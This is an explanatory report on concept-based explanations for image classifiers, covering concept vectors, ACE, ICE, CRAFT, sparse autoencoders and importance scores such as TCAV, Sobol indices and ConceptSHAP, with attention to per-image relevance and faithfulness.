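# Concept-based explanations of single predictions: from class-wide concept rankings to the relevance of a concept in one image

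## What it means to explain one prediction or a whole class by concepts

Concept-based explanations describe what an image classifier uses in terms that people recognise, such as stripes, wheels or grass. They belong to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models whose millions of parameters nobody can interpret directly. Many of these methods identify the concepts that matter for a whole class, such as those that matter when the network labels photographs "zebra". A list of concepts for the class does not show how much a concept mattered to a single output, which a doctor with one misread scan or an engineer with one wrongly labelled photograph needs to know.

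### The classifier in two steps

For a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers. A classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers and ends with one score for every class on its list. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, cut the chain at a chosen layer and treat the network as two functions, one after the other:

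$$f(x) = g(h(x))$$

The function $h$ takes the image $x$ to a vector $a = h(x)$, the *activation* at that layer. The function $g$ takes the activation to the *logits*, which are the class scores before a last formula turns them into probabilities. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. (Other papers use other letters, and some swap $g$ and $h$.)

If ResNet-50, a widely used network, is cut just before its final layer, $h$ reduces an image of about 150,000 numbers to 2,048, and $g$ is a single linear map from those to 1,000 logits, one for each class in the ImageNet photograph collection. An earlier cut leaves more of the network in $g$, which is then no longer linear, so it is much harder to tell how any one part of the activation affected the output.

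### What a saliency map leaves out

The older way to explain a single prediction is the *saliency map*, which goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). In its basic form, it shows the derivative of one class's logit with respect to each pixel as a heatmap over the image. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most. Later methods cover or blur parts of the image instead, but they still produce a score for each location.

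Researchers say that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected a prediction but not what the model detected there. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the moon, which a ResNet-50 labels "shovel". A heatmap marks regions of the photograph but doesn't explain why those regions should favour "shovel". The paper's concept explanation names dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. On this account, the network detected the astronaut's trousers as ski pants. The account may not be true, but someone debugging the network could act on an explanation of this kind.

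A concept here is a visual property or part that people can recognise across many images. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* that a concept is hard to define precisely, and instead list three properties it should have. An example of the concept should mean something on its own, its examples should resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should be important for predicting the class. It seems better to leave importance out of the definition, since the purpose of an explanation is to determine how important each concept is.

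### A concept as a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents a concept such as "striped" as a direction in a network's activation space, where each image is a point. An analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through $h$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The classifier's boundary is flat and consists of the points where $v \cdot a + b = 0$, with striped examples mostly on one side. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the *concept vector* for stripes (the literature says "concept activation vector", or CAV).

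This does not require retraining the network, and the example sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine for some of their concepts. Other methods need no hand-picked examples. ACE, by Ghorbani and colleagues, groups similar regions cut from images of a class and treats each group as a concept.

These explanations assume that networks learn to represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) state this assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*, openly in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Even where it holds, concept vectors need careful interpretation. Any set of images yields a vector, even a random set, so a vector doesn't prove that the network represents the concept. Concepts that occur together also tend to get similar vectors. In a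 collection of celebrity portraits described in *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Their vectors point in nearly the same direction, and moving towards "necktie" in a model that generates faces also adds facial hair.

### One image or a whole class

An explanation of one prediction is *local*, and an explanation of a class or of the whole model is *global*. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with medical questions. A local explanation addresses why the model gives a particular patient a diagnosis, while a global one addresses why it gives that diagnosis to similar patients in general.

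Pixel scores can explain a single prediction, but their average over a class's images means little, because the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. A concept such as stripes keeps its meaning across images, which is part of the appeal of concepts for class-wide explanation. The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues, for instance, is the share of a class's images whose class logit would rise with a small step along the concept vector.

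Going from a class-wide explanation to a single prediction is harder than going the other way. Stripes may come first in the class ranking for "zebra", which orders concepts by their importance over many zebra images, but one photograph may show the animal head-on in deep shade, with hardly a stripe visible. The ranking can be correct for the class but wrong for this photograph, so explaining its prediction requires a *per-image relevance* score.

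The words "local" and "global" have a second use. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a method local if it measures the response to tiny changes around an input, and global if it measures a feature's effect relative to a reference point. Both kinds explain a single prediction. In this report, the words refer only to how many images an explanation covers.

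### Four things "relevant" can mean

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of questions people want to ask, such as whether the "human" concept mattered and which concept mattered more. For one image, "matter" can mean at least four things.

*Presence* is how strongly the concept appears in the image or its activation. Canizales and colleagues measure it as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept vector. Another option is the *concept coordinate*, the amount of the concept vector needed to reconstruct the activation. Both measures depend on $h$ but not on $g$, so they don't measure how the network then uses the concept.

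*Sensitivity* is how fast a logit would change if the activation $a$ moved slightly along the concept vector $v$. For class $k$, with logit $g_k$, it is $\nabla g_k(a) \cdot v$.

A concept's *contribution* is the part of the output that a method attributes to the concept, relative to a *baseline*, which is a stated reference without the concept. The simplest form is the difference $g_k(a) - g_k(a')$, where $a'$ is the activation without the concept.

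*Necessity* is binary. A concept is necessary for a prediction if removing it would change the predicted class. Canizales and colleagues test this by erasing the concept from one image's activation and running $g$ on the result.

Invented numbers for one zebra photograph show how much the answers can differ. Suppose the activation has coordinates $s = 2$ for stripes and $b = 1$ for a horse-like body, and the logit of the rival class "horse" is always 3. Four classifiers share $h$ and differ only in how $g$ computes the zebra logit. The baseline is $s = 0$.

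| Classifier | Zebra logit | Presence of stripes | Sensitivity | Contribution | Are stripes necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body only | $4b = 4$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | No: zebra stays at 4 |
| Stripes help | $s + 4b = 6$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | No: zebra falls to 4, still above horse |
| Stripes level off | $2\min(s,1) + 4b = 6$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | No: zebra falls to 4, still above horse |
| Stripes decide | $s + 2b = 4$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes: zebra falls to 2, below horse |

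The body-only classifier encodes the stripes in the image but does not use them in its prediction. Real networks can behave this way. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with the bars coloured red or green independently of their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly and did not need colour to do so, yet the researchers could still build a statistically significant concept vector for colour from its activations. Rane and colleagues review similar findings, including experiments in which removing a property from a network's internal representation often left its predictions unchanged.

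In the classifier where the effect of stripes levels off, sensitivity differs from contribution. The stripes added 2 to the logit, but the photograph has so many that slightly more or fewer would not change it, so the slope is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-variable example of the same problem, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, although the input accounts for the whole output.

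The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, uses the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. When both inputs are zero, the slope is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but the $X_1$ term adds nothing to the output and the $X_2$ term adds all of it. Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, since sensitivity is measured in output per unit of input and contribution in output alone. Schrouff and colleagues note that a large slope for a concept is compatible with raising the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

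Contribution also has a weakness. It depends on the choice of baseline, so a contribution is incomplete unless its baseline is stated. If the baseline for the levelling-off classifier were a faintly striped animal with $s = 1$ instead of an unstriped one, the contribution of the stripes would drop from 2 to 0, even though the network and the photograph would be the same.

A concept's contribution also doesn't show whether the concept is necessary for the prediction. Stripes can contribute 2 to the zebra logit in each of two classifiers, yet removing them may change the label in only one. Whether the label changes depends on how much of zebra's lead over "horse" remains without the stripes, which can't be read from the zebra logit alone. This is one reason to explain the gap between classes instead of a single score. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does this by attributing to concepts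 the margin between the logit of the class in question and that of a named rival.

Testing whether a concept is necessary can also mislead. If either stripes or a bristly mane is enough for a network to keep the label "zebra", erasing only one of them leaves the label unchanged. A test of one concept at a time then finds that neither is necessary, which could be misread as showing that neither matters. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint erasure changes the prediction, and for the smallest sets that suffice to keep it. Their definition requires an erasure that leaves every other concept unchanged. They acknowledge that actual erasure procedures may disturb other concepts too, which is to be expected when the vectors for two concepts, such as beard and necktie, nearly coincide.

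Which of the four meanings of relevance applies depends on the question. Whether a skin-cancer model would have called a mole malignant without the ruler in the picture is a question about necessity, while how much of the malignancy score came from the ruler is a question about contribution. The vocabulary makes it easy for users to mistake the quantity a method computes for another. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, for example, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues use "concept activation" for presence and "concept relevance" for contribution to the logit. They distinguish the two carefully, but a reader who sees only a heatmap of "concept activation" could easily take it for a map of influence.

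### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the model's own computation, and *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models, argue that researchers keep confusing the two, and their argument applies to images without much change. The account of the astronaut and the ski pants is highly plausible, because anyone who has shovelled snow can see how the mistake might come about, but its plausibility is no evidence that the network made the mistake that way. Fel and colleagues, whose paper contains the example, also warn that concepts that make sense to people need not be the ones the model uses.

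Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but is false. An obviously bad explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality at all, because people who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would not need it. The test should not use correct labels either, since they bring in what the model should have done, and a wrong prediction, such as "shovel" for the astronaut, needs an explanation as much as a right one does.

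A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

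Complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. Variation between inputs matters for per-image scores because a method that is faithful on average can still be wrong about a particular image.

The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. Researchers use indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. A test of a concept-based explanation must also match the meaning of relevance that the score is supposed to measure. If erasing the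 stripes from the zebra's activation leaves the label unchanged, that is evidence against a claim that stripes were necessary, but not against a score that reported only how strongly stripes were present.

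## Finding concepts by grouping image regions

Scoring concepts in a photograph requires a list of concepts. An analyst can collect examples by hand, as Kim and colleagues did for stripes, but can then test only concepts someone has already thought of. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), by Ghorbani and colleagues, builds the list automatically by grouping similar image regions. Later methods group differently, which matters for single predictions because the grouping method determines what concept coordinates an image can have.

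### ACE step by step

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) traces the idea of grouping image regions into concepts to earlier work that clustered a network's activations and then looked up the image patches behind each cluster. ACE added segments of several sizes to this approach. It takes a trained classifier and some images of one class as input.

1. A fast segmentation algorithm called SLIC divides each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels). It does this three times, producing 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures.
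2. ACE resizes each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its original proportions, and pads it with grey.
3. The network turns each segment into an activation at a chosen layer.
4. K-means sorts the activations into 25 clusters. This algorithm assigns every point to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
5. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre and discards the rest. It also drops clusters that have few members or draw on only a few images.

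The segments left in a cluster are the examples of one concept, and ACE then ranks the concepts by their TCAV scores.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, with 50 images for each of 100 randomly chosen classes. They used the activations from mixed_8, a late layer that gave the best compromise between earlier layers, which were better at matching textures, and later ones, which were better at matching objects. These settings produce 7,250 segments per class, and the last step keeps at most 1,000 of them.

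The steps correspond to the three properties that the paper requires of a concept. Segmentation is meant to make the examples meaningful, since a segment, unlike a single pixel, can show a wheel. Clustering and removing outliers make the examples coherent, and the TCAV score selects the important concepts.

Discarding outliers makes sense when explaining a class, but it can hide what mattered in a single image. The paper gives the example of a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. ACE removes the grass because it is not a concept of the class. However, the grass might have made the difference to the prediction for that photograph, and no score computed from ACE's list could show this.

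Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on people. In an odd-one-out task, about 30 participants picked the one image out of six that differed conceptually from the others. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from an existing dataset. In a second test, 30 participants compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept's segments as more meaningful in 95.6% of cases. When they described the chosen set in one word, 56% on average used the most frequent word or a synonym.

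These results come from one network of the 2010s. They showed that automatic grouping can produce sets that look as coherent to people as hand-made ones. They are evidence that the concepts are plausible to people, since no participant's answer depended on how the classifier used the concept.

The paper also reports failures. Some clusters made no sense to people, although none ranked among the five most important concepts of a class. Others looked like duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The network may represent the three surfaces differently, or K-means may have split one concept into three, and the paper does not determine which.

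Later researchers objected mostly to the segments. A patch of car door on a grey background is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the activation it produces may partly reflect the grey. *CRAFT*, by Fel and colleagues, lists this bias among ACE's weaknesses, along with the information lost by discarding segments. *FACE* (2025) adds that superpixels can break up objects and create artificial edges.

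### One formula for three methods

K-means can also be seen as a crude way to rebuild activations from a few vectors. Fel and colleagues, in *A Holistic Approach*, use this to put ACE and its successors into a common form. Stack the activations of $n$ images or regions as the rows of a matrix $A$, and look for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx UV^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert A - UV^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

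The expression on the right is the sum of squared errors over all entries. Each of the $k$ columns of $V$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ holds the concept coordinates of one image or region. A single activation $a$ is approximated by $a \approx u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_kv_k$. The residual is the difference between $a$ and this sum.

In this form, K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) solve the same problem and differ only in their constraints. K-means sets exactly one coordinate per activation to 1 and the others to 0. PCA requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. NMF forbids negative numbers in $U$ and $V$.

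An invented example shows what this does to one image. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, the first high for stripes and the second high for grass. One zebra photograph has the activation (3, 2) and another has (2, 3). For each method, the concept vectors below are plausible results from a large set of such photographs (with PCA applied without first subtracting the average).

| Method | Concept vectors | Coordinates of (3, 2) | Coordinates of (2, 3) |
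|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (4, 1) and (1, 4) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| PCA | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 3.5 and 0.7 | 3.5 and −0.7 |
| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 |

K-means assigns the first photograph entirely to stripes and the second entirely to grass, although the two differ only slightly. Its coordinates can't represent that a photograph contains both, or that one animal is more clearly striped than another. ACE reduces this problem by clustering segments, so different parts of a photograph can belong to different concepts, but each segment is still assigned fully to one concept. This is a severe limit for measuring relevance in a single image, because the coordinates give no basis for dividing relevance between overlapping concepts.

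PCA rebuilds both photographs exactly, but its coordinates are hard to interpret. The first vector represents stripes and grass together, and the second represents stripes as opposed to grass, so the second photograph has a negative coordinate on the second vector. PCA also captures whatever varies most, so Fel and colleagues point out that it could miss the dog's head in a class of dogs, because the head appears in every image. PCA can also produce reconstructions with negative entries at layers where the network's outputs are never negative.

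NMF can only add concepts, which favours vectors that look like parts. Several coordinates can be positive at once, and each can be read as the amount of a concept. This is closest to what people mean when they say an image contains some stripes and some grass.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods near the output of three classifiers, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. The methods ranked in the same order on all three classifiers.

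| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Sparsity here appears to be the share of coordinates that are zero. The paper's text defines it as the share that are nonzero, but K-means could not score 0.95 under that definition. For the last column, the researchers extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired the most similar vectors and measured how much they differed.

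NMF is the compromise, with an error close to PCA's and far better stability. Fel and colleagues recommend it for that reason, and the recommendation seems fair if it isn't read as a result about faithfulness. All three columns measure how well the concepts describe activations, so they depend on $h$ and not on $g$. The errors are also large. Even PCA, which has the lowest possible error for a given number of vectors, leaves a relative error of 0.54, so much of the activation remains in the residual, which no concept represents.

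### NMF in practice: ICE and CRAFT

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) dropped the segments in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method, ICE, uses the rough map of the image that a convolutional network keeps until late in its computation. In ResNet-50, the last such map is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, and averaging over the grid gives the activation that the final layer takes as input. ICE treats each position in each image of a class as a row of $A$ and applies NMF to $A$.

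For a new image, ICE keeps the concept vectors fixed and solves only for the coordinates. Each concept then has one coordinate per position. These coordinates can be drawn as a heatmap over the image, and their average is the concept's coordinate for the whole image. The method is called invertible because multiplying the coordinates by the concept vectors gives an approximation of the original activation. This approximation can be run through the rest of the network to check how much information the explanation has lost.

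Zhang and colleagues ran this check with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA reproduced the model's outputs best, NMF came close and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts from PCA or NMF, classification accuracy fell by only 2 to 5%, although the test limited predictions to five top classes.

They also asked 157 people to match a concept highlighted in one image to the right one of five sets of examples. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, people matched 74% of the NMF concepts, 66% of the K-means concepts and 38% of the PCA concepts, where guessing would give 20%. NMF clearly beat PCA in all three set-ups they tried, but its lead over K-means was statistically significant in only one. The analysis excluded participants who scored below chance, and the target images came from the tenth in which the concept was strongest. The result therefore shows that people can recognise a concept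 in a clear example, but the study didn't test photographs where the concept has a small coordinate.

CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, brings back image regions without the grey padding. It cuts random rectangular crops, enlarges them to full size and averages each crop's activation over all positions before applying NMF. Modern classifiers often see crops during training, so these inputs are less alien to them than isolated segments. To explain a new photograph with activation $a$, CRAFT solves

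$$\min_{u \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - uV^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2$$

which finds the non-negative coordinates that rebuild $a$ best from the concepts already found.

CRAFT selects images by the model's prediction, regardless of the correct label. To explain "shovel", it uses the images the network classifies as shovels, including a misclassified image of an astronaut. An analyst who used only correctly classified shovels would probably miss the concepts behind the mistakes.

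Another reason Fel and colleagues give for preferring CRAFT to ICE is that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This doesn't seem to fit Zhang and colleagues' description of ICE. Their method uses the same concept vectors at every position, so moving the grass changes the heatmap but not the concept.

CRAFT can also split a concept that people find hard to understand. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coordinate for that concept and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer. In an odd-one-out test with five crops from the same class, machine-learning experts found the intruder in 70% of cases for the original concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts. Laypeople found it in 61% and 67% of cases, and only their improvement was statistically significant. The gap between these scores and ACE's 99% is weak evidence about which method finds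 better concepts, because the experiments used different images and tasks.

As a sanity check, the researchers ran CRAFT on a network with random weights and obtained drastically different concepts. The difference is reassuring, because a method that found the same concepts in an untrained network would be describing the photographs rather than the model, but it is only a minimal requirement.

NMF's solution need not be unique, a weakness that matters more for single images than for classes. In the zebra example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) also rebuild both photographs exactly without negative numbers. The first photograph's coordinates then change from 3 and 2 to about 1.33 and 0.33. Stripes are one and a half times as strong as grass in the first factorisation, but the stripe-like concept is four times as strong as the grass-like one in the second, even though the photograph and the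 network are the same. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT does not guarantee a unique solution, although they saw little variation between runs.

### Sparse autoencoders

NMF needs activations without negative values. Networks that set negative values to zero at the chosen layer meet this condition, but many newer ones don't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual remedy, *semi-NMF*, which allows negative numbers in the concept vectors but not in the coordinates. Much recent work instead uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE).

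An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. Here the input is an activation $a$ and the code is the list of concept coordinates:

$$u = \sigma(aW + b), \qquad a \approx uV^{\mathsf T}$$

The encoder, with learned weights $W$ and $b$, computes the coordinates in one step, and the function $\sigma$ keeps them non-negative. The decoder rebuilds the activation from concept vectors as NMF does. Training also forces most coordinates to zero. The TopK variant, for example, keeps only the $K$ largest. Because few concepts are active in any one image, the list of concepts can be long, often several times longer than the activation.

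SAEs train in small batches like other neural networks, so they can cover far more data than K-means or NMF usually do. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on all 1.28 million ImageNet images. One of the image networks they studied was DINOv2, which learns without class labels. With 2,000 concepts, a TopK SAE accounted for about 90% of the variance of DINOv2's activations, and semi-NMF accounted for 67%.

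The same experiments showed that SAEs have a serious stability problem. The researchers trained each SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then paired up the concept vectors from different runs. The average cosine similarity between paired vectors was 0.54 for the TopK SAE and 0.93 for semi-NMF. (Higher is better here, unlike in the 2023 comparison, because 1 means identical.) In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run, where the best match had a similarity of only 0.58.

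Fel and colleagues take a value near 0.5 to mean, to a first approximation, that half of the concepts recur and half are new. Because the value is an average, it could also mean that every concept recurs in a distorted form. Either way, someone explaining a single photograph of a rabbit could get a different list of reasons after retraining the SAE, even if the classifier and the photograph stay the same.

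The proposed remedy is an archetypal SAE, in which each concept vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Using all of the activations would take too much computation, so K-means first condenses them into 32,000 representative points. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows small departures from these averages. It reached a stability of 0.93 and still accounted for 89% of the variance, so in this test it combined the strengths of semi-NMF and the ordinary SAE.

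The paper's other two tests call for more caution. One, the plausibility benchmark, measures whether some concept vector points in the same direction as a classifier's weights for each class. With 32,000 concepts on a ResNet-50, RA-SAE scored up to 0.62 and the ordinary SAE 0.31. But an SAE could get a perfect score with one concept per class that simply meant "zebra" or "rabbit", which wouldn't explain anything.

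The other test used collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object got its own concept. Archetypal SAEs reached about 95% accuracy, and the other methods between 76% and 84%. If each object is equally likely to appear, a detector that always answered "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. The other methods may therefore have separated the objects less well than their scores suggest, which makes the archetypal result look better by comparison.

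Researchers were still working on stability in 2026. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue on theoretical grounds that different training runs are likely to produce different concepts and coordinates, and propose changes to the TopK design that reduce this. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the concepts that recur across runs carry most of the signal relevant to predictions, while those that don't recur have little effect individually. They also found that a group of unstable concepts can reflect a stable low-dimensional subspace, which each run divides up differently. If that holds for image classifiers, an analyst could trust the group more than any one concept in it.

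In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the encoder, because a single pass through it gives worse coordinates than solving a small optimisation problem for each input, as CRAFT does. When they replaced the encoder with such a solver, agreement between runs rose by 17.6% for concept vectors and 35.9% for coordinates, relative to the average of six SAE methods. The gain for coordinates matters more here because a per-image score depends on them as well as on the vectors.

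### Choices that the user must make

All of these methods require the user to make decisions, and a poor decision can change an image's explanation as much as changing the image would.

Superpixels are quick to compute but often cut across objects. HU-MCD, by Grobrügge and colleagues, instead uses Segment Anything, a modern segmentation model. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a rival method based on sparse autoencoders, argues that such masks find parts and backgrounds well but have trouble with textures, colours and subtypes of objects. Crops and grid positions avoid segmentation but may mix an object with its surroundings. The usual sign of a bad choice of regions is a concept whose examples share little more than an outline, a patch of padding or a background.

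Zhang and colleagues recommend taking concepts from the last layer, where $g$ is linear and a concept therefore has the same weight in every image. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues also found that their measures of concept quality generally favoured the last block of a ResNet-50. However, CRAFT points out that a network gradually merges the images of a class as it nears its output, which can blend distinct concepts. A layer that is too late thus produces concepts whose examples seem to have nothing in common, while one that is too early produces mostly colours and edges. A concept's influence is therefore easiest to measure in the last layer, but the most readable concepts may not come from there.

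Using too few concepts groups unrelated things together and increases the residual, while using too many produces near-duplicates, like ACE's three kinds of sea. Duplicates do more harm in a per-image explanation than in a gallery of concepts, because importance may be divided between two versions of "stripes", making each look unimportant. When the number of concepts increases, PCA keeps the existing vectors and adds new ones, but NMF recomputes all of them, so requesting 20 concepts instead of 10 can change the stripe coordinate of the same photograph.

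ACE, ICE and CRAFT normally use images from one class at a time. This keeps the list of concepts short and specific, but a rare class may have too few images for NMF to find useful concepts. A list made for "zebra" may also lack the concepts needed to describe an unusual photograph, or those that favour the rival class "horse". An SAE trained on all classes uses the same set of concepts for every prediction, but someone has to interpret thousands of them.

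Non-negative least squares returns coordinates for any input, even one that the concepts hardly describe, so a poor fit to one photograph is easy to overlook. The photograph's own residual, relative to the size of its activation, is a better warning than the average error over the class. A second check is to repeat the extraction with another seed or another subset of images. If the photograph's leading concepts change, they reflect the extraction at least as much as the classifier.

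## Ranking concepts for a class, and reading the ranking for one image

After finding concepts, concept-discovery methods score each one's importance to the class. This step is needed because, as Fel and colleagues point out in *A Holistic Approach*, a grass concept may help to rebuild the activation of a St Bernard photograph even if the network doesn't need grass to recognise the dog. ACE and ICE use the TCAV score, CRAFT uses an index from sensitivity analysis, and ConceptSHAP uses a formula from game theory. All three scores reduce many images to one number per concept, but each loses different information.

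### The TCAV score

The TCAV score starts from a quantity that belongs to a single image. For each image $x$ of class $k$, Kim and colleagues compute the sensitivity of the class logit to the concept vector $v$. The score is the share of images for which this is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k(v) = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images with the label $k$.

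The score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity, so two concepts can both score 1 even if one has a hundred times the effect of the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could account for the sizes, but they chose the share because it is easy to interpret. The score also doesn't show whether a particular image is an exception. If stripes score 0.9, for example, one zebra photograph in ten has a sensitivity of zero or below, and it could be any of them.

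Any set of images yields a vector, so the researchers add a significance test. They train the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the test removed a "dotted" concept that had a high score for zebras. Even with the test, TCAV gives false positives on some synthetic data.

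### CRAFT's Sobol index

In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues object that the gradients of neural networks are noisy, and that the noise in a TCAV score grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output. Their alternative changes the concept coordinates by large amounts and measures how much the output varies. It multiplies every coordinate in $u$ by its own random number between 0 and 1. With $M$ for these multipliers and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the output is

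$$Y = g_k\big((u \odot M)V^{\mathsf T}\big)$$

and the *total Sobol index* of concept $i$ is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except the one for concept $i$. To compute the numerator, hold the other multipliers fixed, let only $M_i$ vary, and take the variance of the output. Then average this variance over many settings of the other multipliers. A concept that the classifier doesn't use has an index of 0.

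The index is called "total" because it includes a concept's interactions with other concepts. For example, if the output is $M_1M_2$, each concept matters only when the other is present, and each has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices add up to more than 1 because the joint effect is counted in both, so they shouldn't be read as percentages of the prediction.

Because the Sobol index uses large changes, it can detect a concept that a slope misses. In the zebra classifier whose logit levels off as stripes increase, the sensitivity to stripes is zero, but multipliers below one half remove enough stripes to lower the logit. The Sobol index is therefore correctly above zero.

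However, because variance has no direction, a concept that lowers the logit by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3. When $g$ is linear, the index is the concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. Squaring exaggerates the lead of the strongest concept, so contributions of 6 and 2 become indices of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ also removes the overall scale, so two photographs can have the same indices even if the concepts move the logit ten times as far in one as in the other.

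CRAFT applies the Sobol index to a class's images together, while *A Holistic Approach* defines it for the coordinates of one image. Both the TCAV score and the Sobol index therefore have a per-image version, and the class ranking combines these versions across images.

### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP has no per-image version. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from the *completeness* of a set of concepts, which is roughly how accurate the classifier would remain if it received only the concepts.

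They first measure how close each region of an image is to each concept vector, and set small values to zero. The resulting concept scores for a set $S$ are $c_S(x)$. A small network $q$ learns to turn these scores back into an activation, which then goes through the rest of the classifier. Completeness compares the accuracy of this detour with that of the original classifier, after subtracting the accuracy $p_0$ of random guessing from both:

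$$\eta(S) = \frac{\max_q P\big[g(q(c_S(x))) \text{ gives the label } y\big] - p_0}{P\big[f(x) \text{ gives the label } y\big] - p_0}$$

A value of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness of the whole set $C$ of $n$ concepts among its members by their *Shapley values*, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players:

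$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

Concepts are added one at a time, and the score of concept $i$ is how much completeness rises when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole set, and a concept that never improves completeness scores zero.

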